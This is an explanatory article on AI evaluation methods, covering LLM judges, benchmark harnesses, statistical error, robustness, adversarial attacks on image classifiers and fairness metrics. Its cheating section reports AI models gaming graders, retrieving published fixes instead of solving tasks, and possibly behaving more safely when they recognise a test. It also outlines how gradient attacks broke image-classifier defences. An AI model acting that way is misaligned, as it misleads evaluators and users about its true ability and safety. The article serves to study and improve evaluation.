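Percentage agreement can make a poor judge look good. If people approve 90 of 100 answers, a judge that approves everything agrees with them 90% of the time without distinguishing good answers from bad. This judge would score zero on statistics that correct for chance agreement. Caban examined 55 papers on evaluating agents, published from 2022 to 2026, and found that 26 reported no such statistic. Caban chose the papers partly to illustrate known problems, so the proportion doesn't describe the whole field. Three language models classified the same papers as a check. They agreed closely with Caban on the 26, but less on how many papers had used an unsuitable, incomplete or missing statistic. For that broader group, the figures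 from Caban and the three models ranged from 60.7% to 84.4%.

A judge does most damage to a comparison when it makes different mistakes about different models. Let p be the share of a model's answers that are good, s the share of good answers that the judge accepts and f the share of bad answers that it accepts. The judge's pass rate is

q = sp + f(1 − p).

Suppose that 60% of a model's answers are good, and that the judge accepts 95% of good answers (s) and 20% of bad ones (f). The model's score (q) is then 65%. An evaluator who knows s and f from human grades can recover the true share of good answers with p = (q − f) / (s − f). Now suppose that 60% of a second model's answers are also good, but its bad answers are so persuasive that the judge accepts 40% of them. Its score is 73%, and correcting it with the first model's error rates gives 71% instead of 60%. The evaluator would need human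 grades for both models to see that they are equally good.

In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) writes that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which might not match what the user wants. This is an impression from use, and he gives no error rates for any grader.

Language models also play the users in some tests of agents, which causes similar problems. Caban cites a study by Seshadri and colleagues in which an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 points depending on which model played the customer. Compared with real people in four countries, the simulated customers made agents look worse on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. The simulated customers also asked more questions and were more polite than the real people.

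Caban proposes that such losses compound from stage to stage. If task design preserves 70% of the valid information, simulated users 80% and grading 75%, then at most 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 42% remains. This is a useful warning against judging each stage separately, but Caban presents it as a heuristic. It assumes that the stages fail independently, and Caban could not estimate how much information grading preserves for any of the benchmarks examined.

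### Fixed conditions or the best achievable score

In July 2026, OpenAI looked into why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly at ARC-AGI-3. The standard set-up deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time with only its past moves and brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the set-up also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI changed the set-up to match how its own products work, keeping the reasoning and summarising long histories instead of cutting them off. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much.

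ARC Prize responded that it excludes provider-specific settings from its official scores to keep comparisons fair, The Decoder reported. When OpenAI released GPT-6 in September, ARC Prize began publishing results from both a standard set-up and one adapted to each provider. The table combines ARC Prize's figures with those in *ARC Prize 2026*, a news report on the year's results (Faisal, 2026).

| Model | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
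|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score in the standard set-up, and GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest in the adapted one. The adapted score for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, a table that does not list the set-up, but it is so far above the model's standard score that it almost certainly comes from the adapted set-up.

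ARC Prize says the two set-ups measure different things. The standard one shows how models compare when each has the same minimal interface and must choose what to write down, while the adapted one shows how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it. The adapted score is generally more useful to a company choosing a product, provided the product includes those features. A researcher testing whether a new model is better than an old one needs to use the same set-up for both.

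Comparing scores from different set-ups can be very misleading. ARC Prize's results table lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 99.95% for GPT-6, a rise of 92 points in two months, but the first score comes from the standard set-up and the second from the adapted one. In the standard set-up, GPT-6 scored 62.7%, a rise of 55 points. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, overcorrects, since a 55-point rise in the same set-up is a large improvement in the model.

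Fixed conditions can still favor some models over others. Deleting private reasoning handicaps a model more if its developer trained it to rely on that reasoning. ARC Prize defends the restriction by arguing that the set-up supplies all the information needed to solve each game, and that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to manage with it. That is a reasonable position for a benchmark about general intelligence, but it makes note-taking part of what the benchmark measures. The conditions also change over time. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* mentions a revised default prompt that explicitly invites models to carry information forward.

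Nobody knows when they have reached a model's best achievable performance. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games in the standard set-up, 38.3% with OpenAI's settings and 95.35% with the tools built by Zeng and colleagues. Each score shows that the model can do at least that well, but none sets an upper limit. When evaluators want to rule out a dangerous ability, a low score may only mean that they used a weak set-up. In comparisons between models, if a developer spends far more time improving the set-up for its own model than for a competitor's, the competitor's score is a poor baseline, a problem that Liao and colleagues found researchers complaining about.

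### How much of a lead is chance

Even with identical set-ups, a small lead may be luck. If a model answers a share p of n items correctly, and the items are a random sample, the standard error of its score is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n).

For a score of 80% on 500 items, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so the result is 80% plus or minus 3.5 points. If evaluators drew many such samples, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the model's accuracy on the whole population of items.

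Suppose a second model scores 83%. Treating the two scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is √(SE₁² + SE₂²), which gives a lead of 3 plus or minus 4.8 points. The lead could easily be chance. But the models answered the same questions, and the evaluator can use that fact:

| | Model B right | Model B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model A right | 390 | 10 |
| Model A wrong | 25 | 75 |

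The 465 items on which the models agree do not favour either one. Write b for the 25 items that only model B got right and c for the 10 that only model A got right. The difference is (b − c) / n, or 3 points, and its standard error is

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = 1.2 points.

The lead is now 3 plus or minus 2.3 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The scores and items are the same, but the paired calculation is more precise because questions that are easy or hard for both models no longer add noise to the comparison. It requires each model's result on every item, which a leaderboard of overall scores doesn't provide.

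These formulas assume that the items are independent. Many reading tests ask several questions about the same passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends treating such groups as clusters, and reports that the correct standard error can be more than three times the one calculated by assuming independence. For clusters of m items each, with a correlation of r between results in the same cluster, a common approximation multiplies the standard error by √(1 + (m − 1)r). If the 500 items were five questions on each of 100 passages, and r were 0.3, the interval of plus or minus 3.5 points would widen to plus or minus 5.2.

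A model can also get different scores on the same items from one run to the next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks from three models in two set-ups. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. Even when they set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its next token, to zero, the standard deviation between runs was more than 1.5 points. Research papers commonly report improvements of 2 or 3 points, and some of these may be noise if each model was run only once.

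If pᵢ is the model's chance of solving item i, and outcomes on different items are independent, the variance of a score averaged over K runs of the same n items is

Var = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / (Kn²).

On a 500-item test, a model's score would vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points if the model had an even chance of passing 45% of the tasks and always passed or always failed each of the rest. Averaging five runs would reduce the standard deviation to about 0.7 points. Repeated runs use the same items, so they can't show how the model would do on different tasks.

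The right interval therefore depends on the claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed items from accuracy on the wider population of similar items. Only variation between runs matters for the first, while the choice of items adds uncertainty to the second and usually widens its interval. Neither interval includes the effects of prompts or hardware. Anthropic says its 6-point hardware effect comes on top of the statistical error. In its 2026 draft guidance on automated benchmark evaluations, NIST asks evaluators to quantify uncertainty and describe how they ran the test.

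### Cheating and test recognition

Statistical methods can't detect when an agent satisfies a grader without doing what the task was meant to test, for instance by finding a published solution. Cursor, a company that makes AI programming tools, used an agent to audit the records of runs on SWE-bench Pro and concluded that in 63% of the tasks Claude Opus 4.8 passed, the model had retrieved an existing fix instead of working one out.

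Under stricter conditions, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The drop is much smaller than the audit might suggest, since the 63% of passes it flagged made up 55 points of the original score. The model could apparently solve many of those tasks without help, though it may still have found some of the fixes. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%, which widened the gap between the two models from 12 points to 19. The original scores had therefore overstated how well both models performed and understated the gap between them.

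One model lost 14 points and the other lost 21, so it isn't safe to assume that cheating raises all scores equally. These losses may not carry over to other benchmarks, where the opportunities to cheat are different. Evaluators can reduce the problem by controlling what an agent can access and by reading records of its work as well as counting passes.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved an AUC of 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.92 for people. This result doesn't show that models behave differently when they recognise a test, and newer models may be better or worse at recognising one.

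If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the error could be large. Suppose a model behaves safely 99% of the time when it recognises a test and 90% of the time otherwise, and it recognises 80% of the test items. Its score would be 0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 90% = 97.2%. The measured failure rate would be about 3%, but the rate in ordinary use would be 10% if the model never mistook ordinary use for a test. Adding more items of the same kind would only make evaluators more confident in the wrong figure. They would need more realistic tests, or evidence from actual use, to discover the difference.

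## Robustness

Researchers use the word "robustness" for at least four properties, which differ in what changes and in who or what picks the change:

- **Stability under rewording:** the model gives the same answer when somebody rephrases a question or mistypes a word without altering the meaning.
- **Robustness to natural distribution shift:** the model stays accurate on real data that differs from its training data, such as photographs that other people took in other places.
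- **Corruption robustness:** the model stays accurate when noise, blur or fog degrades its inputs at random.
- **Adversarial robustness:** the model stays accurate when an opponent picks the worst input for it.

A spam filter that handles a hurried customer's typos may still fail against a spammer. Both might make the same typo, but the spammer can try thousands and keep the one that gets past the filter.

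### Average case and worst case

Let T be a set of permitted changes, each of which turns an input x into t(x) without affecting the correct answer y. For a model f, there are two ways to summarise accuracy over T:

average-case accuracy = E[1[f(t(x)) = y]], over cases (x, y) and changes t drawn from T,

worst-case accuracy = E[min over t in T of 1[f(t(x)) = y]], over cases (x, y).

The worst-case figure counts an item only if the model gets it right under every change in T.

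Suppose a test has 100 items, each in five wordings, and a model gets 90 items right in each wording. Its average-case accuracy is 90%. Its worst-case accuracy, the share of items it gets right in all five wordings, is also 90% if it misses the same ten items each time, but 50% if it misses a different ten each time. The score on each wording is 90% in both cases, so only item-by-item results can distinguish them. With k wordings and a score of p on each, worst-case accuracy can range from 1 − k(1 − p), or zero if that is negative, to p. With ten wordings, the model in the example could miss every item at least once, giving it a worst-case accuracy of zero.

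The evaluator has to choose T, the set of changes to test. Adding changes to T can lower worst-case accuracy but never raise it, so a low figure may reflect a fragile model or a very demanding set. The evaluator cannot avoid this choice by including every possible change. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) calls measuring robustness to every possible corruption an ill-posed problem, because nobody has a formal description of them all. For average-case accuracy, the evaluator must also decide how often each change occurs.

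Whether variation in a model's answers counts as measurement error depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. If the aim is to find out how much anatomy a model knows, differences between question wordings, like those between prompt layouts, are measurement error, and averaging over many wordings reduces it. But an evaluator who wants to know whether patients will get the same answer however they phrase a question needs to measure those differences, and averaging hides them.

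### Typos and rewording

According to the survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025), most papers on spelling mistakes compare a model's scores with and without them. HELM (2022) used a stricter measure. It put each question into lower case, introduced contractions such as "it's", tried to misspell one word in ten and added extra spaces, then recorded the lower of the model's scores on the original and altered versions. TNLG v2, a model with 530 billion parameters, fell from 72.6% to 38.9% on questions about books and film scripts. HELM did not cover adversarial attacks, which would have needed too many queries to each model, or natural shift, which is hard to define without knowing what a model was trained on.

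Other papers use "robustness" for quite different quantities. *Dynaboard* (2021) scored it as the share of predictions, correct or not, that stayed the same after typos and similar edits. *Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers* (2025) measured how much accuracy each model lost compared with its own results on clean text. When the prompt was in all capitals, a standard model that reads text as tokens lost three times as much accuracy as one that reads individual bytes.

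*Going Deeper With Memories* (2026) averaged scores on clean text and five kinds of altered text from HellaSwag, a benchmark in which models choose the best of four endings to a passage. The new model scored 29.00% and a standard one scored 27.73%. Guessing would score 25%, so neither model had much accuracy to lose, and the new model's small lead is weak evidence of robustness.

A model that ignores the question can give the same answer however the question is worded, and this seems to have happened in a large study. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) tested 34 language models on about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks. They used GPT-4o mini to write five paraphrases of each question and kept the answer options and their order unchanged. More consistent models tended to be less accurate among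 those with up to 15 billion parameters (a correlation of −0.51), but more accurate among larger models (0.79).

Six of the smaller models had almost identical scores on each benchmark, all between 22% and 27%, as they would if they all chose the same option number every time. HELM partly guarded against such models by also using edits that changed the correct answer in two of its scenarios, so a model had to change its answer too.

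On average, the models in Lunardi and colleagues' study gave more than one answer to between 15% and 30% of questions, depending on the benchmark. The researchers then picked one of the six wordings of each question at random, scored the models on the resulting test, and repeated this 1,000 times. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 models did better on the original wording than on these mixed tests, five did about equally well and one did worse. The models' ranking hardly changed. Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of models in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, was above 0.9 on every benchmark. Scores on the original questions were therefore good enough for comparing these models, but they tended to overstate how well the models would do with other wordings.

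The reason scores fell is less clear. Some models may have memorised the original questions. More models tended to lose accuracy on older benchmarks, which would fit this explanation, but with only six benchmarks the trend was not statistically significant. The paraphrases, which nobody checked by hand, may also have been less clear than the originals. Average accuracy was 54% on both the first and the fifth paraphrase, which suggests that the two were equally hard, but both could still have been less clear than the original questions.

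Smaller studies have found similar results. *RoParQ* (2025) paraphrased questions from MMLU and three other benchmarks and found that larger models were generally more consistent, though gaps remained. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) found that two seven-billion-parameter models lost 6 to 10 percentage points on reworded science questions. One model's score on 300 easy questions fell from 90% to 84%, a loss of 6 ± 5.4 points if the two scores are treated as independent. The other model wrote the paraphrases, so errors in the paraphrases may have caused some of the mistakes.

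All these tests assume that the edit leaves the correct answer unchanged. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations* (2021) makes this assumption for small typos, which software can add automatically. Replacing or deleting words can change the meaning, so the paper reports checking those edits by hand and discarding the bad ones.

*Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) tested how accurately a language model graded students' answers after software had altered them. Paraphrasing made little difference, typos and scanning errors made the grades less accurate, and replacing words with synonyms reduced accuracy the most. But in the failures that the paper examined, the synonym had changed the meaning or broken the grammar. The model may have been right to mark those answers down, in which case the test counted correct grades as errors.

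### Corrupted images and new photographs

Image researchers faced the problem of separating robustness from accuracy earlier. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, created ImageNet-C by applying 15 kinds of damage to ImageNet photographs, including blur, snow and heavy compression, at five levels of severity. Some kinds of damage make images much harder to recognise than others, so they divided each network's errors by those of AlexNet, an older network. If E(s, c) is the error rate at severity s of corruption c, the corruption error is

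CE(c) = Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s, c).

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average over the 15 corruptions. The relative mCE first subtracts each network's error rate on uncorrupted images, so it measures how much error the corruptions add. AlexNet scores 100 on both by definition, and lower scores are better.

| Network | Error on clean images | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100 | 100 |
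| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 |

ResNet-50 made fewer mistakes on damaged images, but its accuracy dropped slightly more between clean images and damaged ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that most of the apparent gains in corruption robustness came from gains in accuracy. Someone choosing a classifier for a foggy road would still want ResNet-50, because it makes fewer mistakes in fog. The size of the drop matters more to a researcher who wants to know whether newer designs handle fog itself any better.

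They also asked researchers not to train networks on the corruptions in the test. A network trained on the benchmark's own snow and blur could score well without handling other kinds of corruption any better.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, took up the same problem for unaltered photographs from new sources. In their example, one model's accuracy falls from 80% on the standard test to 75% on new data, while another's falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is slightly better on the new data but loses nearly three times as much. Since more accurate models usually do better on new data too, they compared each model with what its standard accuracy would predict:

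effective robustness = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ is accuracy on the new data, and β is a trend fitted to ordinary models. The straight line that Recht and colleagues found for their rebuilt ImageNet test set can serve as a rough β. It predicts 68.6% for a model with a standard accuracy of 80%, and 79.7% for one with 90%. The models in the example would then have effective robustness of +6.4 and −3.7 points.

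Positive effective robustness doesn't prove that a training method is worth using, because the method might lower accuracy on both the original and the new data while lifting the model above the trend. Taori and colleagues therefore calculated relative robustness, which is accuracy on the new data with the method minus accuracy without it. On one set of nearly identical video frames, networks trained to resist adversarial attacks had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points. But among those using ResNet-50, a common design, relative robustness averaged −8.5 points, meaning that ordinary training would have produced better accuracy on those frames.

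The study covered 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Most methods intended to improve robustness left models on or near the trend for the new photographs. Training on far more data sometimes helped, but only slightly. In the best case on the rebuilt ImageNet test, it cut the accuracy loss from 8.6 points to 7.5. One network trained on 300 million images ended up slightly below the trend.

### Attacks on image classifiers

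Measuring adversarial robustness requires finding the worst input, so the result depends heavily on how well the evaluator searches. In a common version of the test, the evaluator may use any image in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than ε. Researchers often set ε to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 of 256 brightness levels, so the picture looks the same to a person.

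No one can try all those images. An attacker who has the model's weights can instead calculate the gradient of its error, which shows whether making each pixel brighter or darker would push the model towards a mistake. The attack repeats the step

xᵢ₊₁ = Clip(xᵢ + α × sign(∇L(xᵢ, y))),

where L is the model's error, α is the size of the step, and Clip returns any pixel that has moved too far to the permitted range.

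This search fails when the gradient is missing or misleading, even if harmful images are easy to find by other means. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on the gradient being missing or misleading. New attacks defeated six of those completely and one partially, while staying within the limits on the attacker stated in each defence's paper.

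One of the seven defences, thermometer encoding, turned each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became 1111110000. Most tiny changes to a pixel leave the row unchanged, so the gradient doesn't show an attacker which way to change the pixel. The paper that proposed the defence combined it with training on attacked images and reported 80% accuracy under its own attack. Athalye and colleagues ran the network normally but calculated the gradient as if the encoding were smooth, and accuracy fell to 30%. Training on attacked images without the encoding gave 47%, so the encoding had apparently made the network weaker.

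In the original results, images designed to fool a different network cut accuracy to 67%, while the direct attack left it at 80%. This was a warning sign, because an attacker with full access could have used those same images, so full access should never produce a weaker attack. Athalye and colleagues listed this pattern among five signs of misleading gradients. Researchers later began using the list as a test that a defence could pass, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defence can show none of the five signs and still appear strong because of misleading gradients.

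The recommended remedy was an adaptive attack, which an attacker designs after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of how it works. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They broke all 13 of the recent defences they studied, although almost all of these had already been tested with adaptive attacks. Twelve of the 13 teams behind the defences accepted that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply.

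The result shows that testing a defence with an adaptive attack was not enough to establish its robustness. It doesn't show that every defence of the period was worthless, because Tramèr and colleagues picked the 13 to illustrate different ideas. Some teams had reused an adaptive attack from an earlier paper without adapting it to their own defence. Others had set the attack to maximise a quantity that didn't correspond to fooling the model, so even a perfect search could have failed. The successful attacks were simpler than the teams' own and used well-known tools, which is why the paper calls the problem "methodological rather than technical".

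### Upper and lower bounds

A failed attack is weak evidence of robustness, because a better attack might succeed. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. If an attack fools a model on 45 of 100 images, for example, the model's worst-case accuracy is at most 55%. Evaluators can tighten the bound by running several attacks and counting an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all of them. If one attack fools the model on 40 of the 100 images and another fools it on a different 40, accuracy is 60% under each attack alone but 20% under the two combined.

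A lower bound requires certification, meaning a proof that no change in a stated set can alter the model's answer on a given input. The two kinds of evidence enclose the true value:

certified accuracy ≤ worst-case accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

If a proof guarantees that a model withstands every allowed attack on 40 of 100 test images, and the best known attack fools it on 45, its worst-case accuracy on those 100 images is between 40% and 55%.

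Testing every possible input gives the same guarantee as a proof when the set of inputs is small enough. *Robust Encodings* (2020) considers typos that insert, delete or replace one letter, or swap two, inside each word. Even "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 such variants. The paper's method converts words to codes before they reach the model. Many misspellings share a code, so few distinct inputs often remain and software can test them all. This gives the model's exact worst-case performance on those typos, but no guarantee about words with two typos or about paraphrases.

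Every certificate covers only a limited set of changes to an input. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes attacks that defeated certified defences. If a proof is correct, such an attack must use a change that the proof didn't cover. A change to an image can look harmless to a person and still fall outside the covered set, which is chosen for mathematical convenience.

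The same reasoning applies to defences for language models, where surviving a set of known attacks is no guarantee against new ones.

### A single robustness score

HELM found a strong correlation between accuracy and robustness across its 30 models. This supports the best argument for a single robustness score, which is that good models tend to be good at everything. But the correlation doesn't show that different kinds of robustness have anything in common beyond accuracy. It was also partly built in, because a model's robustness score in HELM could never be higher than its accuracy.

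Taori and colleagues tested whether image classifiers' robustness to artificial changes predicts their robustness to natural shifts, using models trained with a special method or extra data. Effective robustness on the rebuilt ImageNet test had a correlation of 0.24 with a standard measure of robustness to corruptions and −0.05 with one for adversarial attacks. A model could do much better than expected on blurred and noisy images but no better than expected on new photographs. Some individual corruptions, such as blur, were better predictors than the average over all corruptions, but none was reliable for every kind of natural shift.

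Adversarial logit pairing was designed to defend networks against deliberate attacks, but other researchers soon found attacks that defeated it. Hendrycks and Dietterich nevertheless found that, on small images, a network trained with it changed its answer 41% less often under ordinary noise, blur and movement. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) cites evidence of the reverse, that networks can withstand random noise and remain vulnerable to attack. Averaging the two kinds of robustness would therefore give similar scores to models with opposite strengths.

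These results come from image classifiers that are now several years old, and the correlations may differ for current models. Even so, the results show that one kind of robustness can't be assumed from another. A company that reads scanned forms could still build a useful combined score by weighting smudges, creases and poor lighting by how often each occurs. A spam filter has no such fixed frequencies to weight by, because spammers will keep using whichever change to their messages gets past it.

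## Fairness

Anyone who tests a model for fairness must first decide what fairness requires, and people disagree about that. Two employers can agree on every fact about their applicants and still disagree about whether to hire equal shares of men and women. Every fairness metric builds in an answer to such questions, so choosing one means taking a moral position. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

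Some complaints about unfair models are about unequal treatment or performance. For example, a model might reject a larger share of qualified applicants from one group than from another, or make more mistakes on one group's questions. Other complaints are about stereotyped or demeaning content. A chatbot could answer every group's questions equally well and still make every nurse in its stories a woman.

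### Three definitions in conflict

The best-known dispute about unequal treatment concerns COMPAS, a commercial program that scores American defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that the rating was equally reliable for both groups, because about the same share of black and white defendants rated high-risk went on to reoffend. Both claims were true, but they relied on different definitions of fairness.

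Let Y be 1 if a person has the property that a model is looking for, Ŷ be 1 if the model flags that person, and G be the person's group. Three common definitions are:

- **Demographic parity:** the model flags the same share of each group, so P(Ŷ = 1 | G) is equal across groups.
- **Equal error rates:** the model misses the same share of people who have the property and wrongly flags the same share of people who don't, so P(Ŷ = 1 | Y, G) is equal across groups for both values of Y.
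- **Equal precision:** the same share of flagged people in each group have the property, so P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G) is equal across groups.

ProPublica compared error rates and Northpointe compared precision. To see how these definitions of fairness conflict, suppose a company uses a model to screen 100 applicants from each of two groups. Half of group A and 20% of group B could do the job. In both groups, the model picks 80% of the suitable applicants and 20% of the unsuitable ones.

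| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants | 50 | 20 |
| Suitable applicants picked | 40 | 16 |
| Unsuitable applicants picked | 10 | 16 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 32% |
| Precision | 80% | 50% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |

The two groups have equal error rates and accuracy, but different selection rates and precision. The company could raise precision in group B to 80% by picking the same 16 suitable applicants and only four unsuitable ones. An unsuitable applicant would then have a 5% chance of selection in group B and a 20% chance in group A, so the error rates would no longer match. If the company instead picked 50 people from group B to equalise the selection rates, at least 30 of them would be unsuitable, so precision in that group could not exceed 40%.

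No cleverer model would avoid this conflict unless it made far fewer mistakes. If p is the base rate, meaning the share of a group that has the property, then

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × true positive rate.

Chouldechova uses this relation to show that when base rates differ, a tool with equal precision across groups can't also have equal error rates. The exception is a tool that never wrongly flags anyone, because its false positive rate is zero in both groups. Among the 6,150 defendants Chouldechova analysed, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If precision and true positive rates were equal for both groups, those base rates alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. Some critics objected that ProPublica had set its cutoff for high risk too low, at 4 out of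 10, but a large imbalance remained at the critics' preferred cutoff of 7.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for tools that give probabilities, using three conditions. The first, calibration within groups, requires for example that 70% of the people in each group who score 70% have the property the tool predicts. The second requires that people who have the property get the same average score in both groups, and the third requires the same for people who don't have it. A tool can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

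A little algebra shows why. Let y be the average score of people with the property and x the average score of people without it. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to its base rate:

p = py + (1 − p)x, and therefore x/(1 − y) = p/(1 − p).

If x and y are the same in both groups, the left side of the second equation is the same too, so p must be as well. The only exception is x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a tool can nearly meet all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or p is nearly the same in both groups. The theorem applies to any way of assigning scores, including by human judgement.

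### Choosing a definition by context

One reply is that nobody needs to satisfy every definition, because the context determines which one matters. Chouldechova argues that demographic parity suits hiring and university admissions, where law or policy may call for it, but is hard to justify in predictions of reoffending.

The harm done by a false positive also depends on how the rating is used. Suppose judges give one year to everyone rated low risk and three years to everyone rated high risk, and the false positive rate is 20% in one group and 5% in the other. Among people who would not reoffend, the average sentence would be 2 × (0.20 − 0.05) = 0.3 years longer in the first group, or almost four months. This is a strong reason to care about false positives, but some American courts use risk scores to decide who gets help to stay out of trouble. In those courts a high-risk rating can be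 a benefit, and the people with the most cause for complaint are those wrongly rated low risk.

Context rules out some definitions of fairness, but sometimes more than one remains. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that if scores are not calibrated within groups, a judge has an incentive to treat two people with the same score differently because of their race. A defendant who would not reoffend can also reasonably object to a higher risk of being wrongly rated than similar defendants in another group. Both concerns arise in the same courtroom, and someone has to decide how much weight to give each.

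The base rates may also be wrong, since records of reoffending usually count arrests rather than crimes. If police arrest members of one group more often for the same behaviour, every figure calculated from those records reflects that difference.

### Dialects and group terms

Language models often write text instead of making yes-or-no decisions, so evaluators need other ways to compare groups. HELM, the 2022 comparison of 30 language models, rewrote questions from Standard American English into African American English and replaced words that indicate race or gender. It then recorded the worst result among the original and altered versions, as in its robustness test.

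HELM also compared performance on text already labeled by group. One test measured how well models predict tweets, in bits per byte, where lower is better. The 175-billion-parameter model OPT scored 1.506 on tweets in White English and 2.114 on tweets in African American English, which is 40% worse. This kind of test captures differences that word substitution can miss, since replacing some words in a tweet doesn't reproduce what a speaker of the other dialect would have written. But it needs group labels, which most of HELM's scenarios lacked.

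Average accuracy can hide a difference between groups. Most models in HELM detected toxic comments about equally well whether the comments mentioned Black or white people. When HELM added typos and similar changes, OPT's accuracy fell from 50.8% to 24.3% on comments mentioning white people, but from 51.3% to 8.8% on comments mentioning Black people.

HELM found a strong correlation between its fairness and accuracy scores. As with robustness, this was partly built in.

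HELM measured bias separately, as an uneven use of language about groups. If a model's output contains five male words and two female ones, their shares are 5/7 and 2/7, and the bias score is the average distance from an even split:

½ × (|5/7 − ½| + |2/7 − ½|) = 0.214.

The even split is a default that evaluators can change, and it is another moral choice. Under this default, a model that described American nurses as men and women in proportion to their actual numbers would score as biased. To score as unbiased, it would have to give men and women equal space, which would misstate who does the job.

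### Pairs of sentences

Other benchmarks test for particular stereotypes. CrowS-Pairs compares the probabilities that a model gives to two nearly identical sentences. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis et al., 2024) describes an example in which one sentence is "People who live in trailer parks are alcoholics" and the other replaces "trailer parks" with "mansions". If the model gives the first sentence a higher probability, that counts as evidence of a stereotype about poor people.

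*Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) examined the benchmarks CrowS-Pairs, StereoSet, WinoBias and Winogender. It found that they often lacked a clear statement of what they measured, and that they relied on ambiguous or unstated ideas about stereotyping.

The item about trailer parks and mansions shows why such results are hard to interpret. It names places to live, so income has to be inferred. A language model also learns which sentences people tend to write, and people may write this insult about trailer parks more often than about mansions. If the model gives the trailer park sentence a higher probability, it may have learned a common prejudice, but the result does not show that it would repeat that prejudice to a user or act on it when assessing a loan.

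The problem extends beyond these four benchmarks. *This Prompt is Measuring &lt;MASK&gt;* (2023), a review of 77 papers that proposed bias tests, found that many tests contained unstated assumptions about language, culture and how a model should behave. It also concluded that the tests cover too few kinds of bias to capture the full extent of the harm.

### What BBQ accuracy measures

The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (*BBQ*) avoids some of these problems by scoring the answers a model gives instead of the probabilities behind them. Parrish, Chen and colleagues (2021) wrote 325 templates about documented stereotypes and expanded them into 58,492 multiple-choice questions. The stereotypes concern nine characteristics, including age, disability, religion and race.

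In one template, a book club has two organisers, a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old, and the model has to say who was forgetful. In the ambiguous version, the passage doesn't answer the question, so the right choice is "unknown" or an equivalent such as "not answerable". The disambiguated version adds that the 22-year-old could not remember some members' names, so the right answer is the 22-year-old. Each version also comes with the opposite question, who was not forgetful, to catch models that tend to pick one label regardless of the question.

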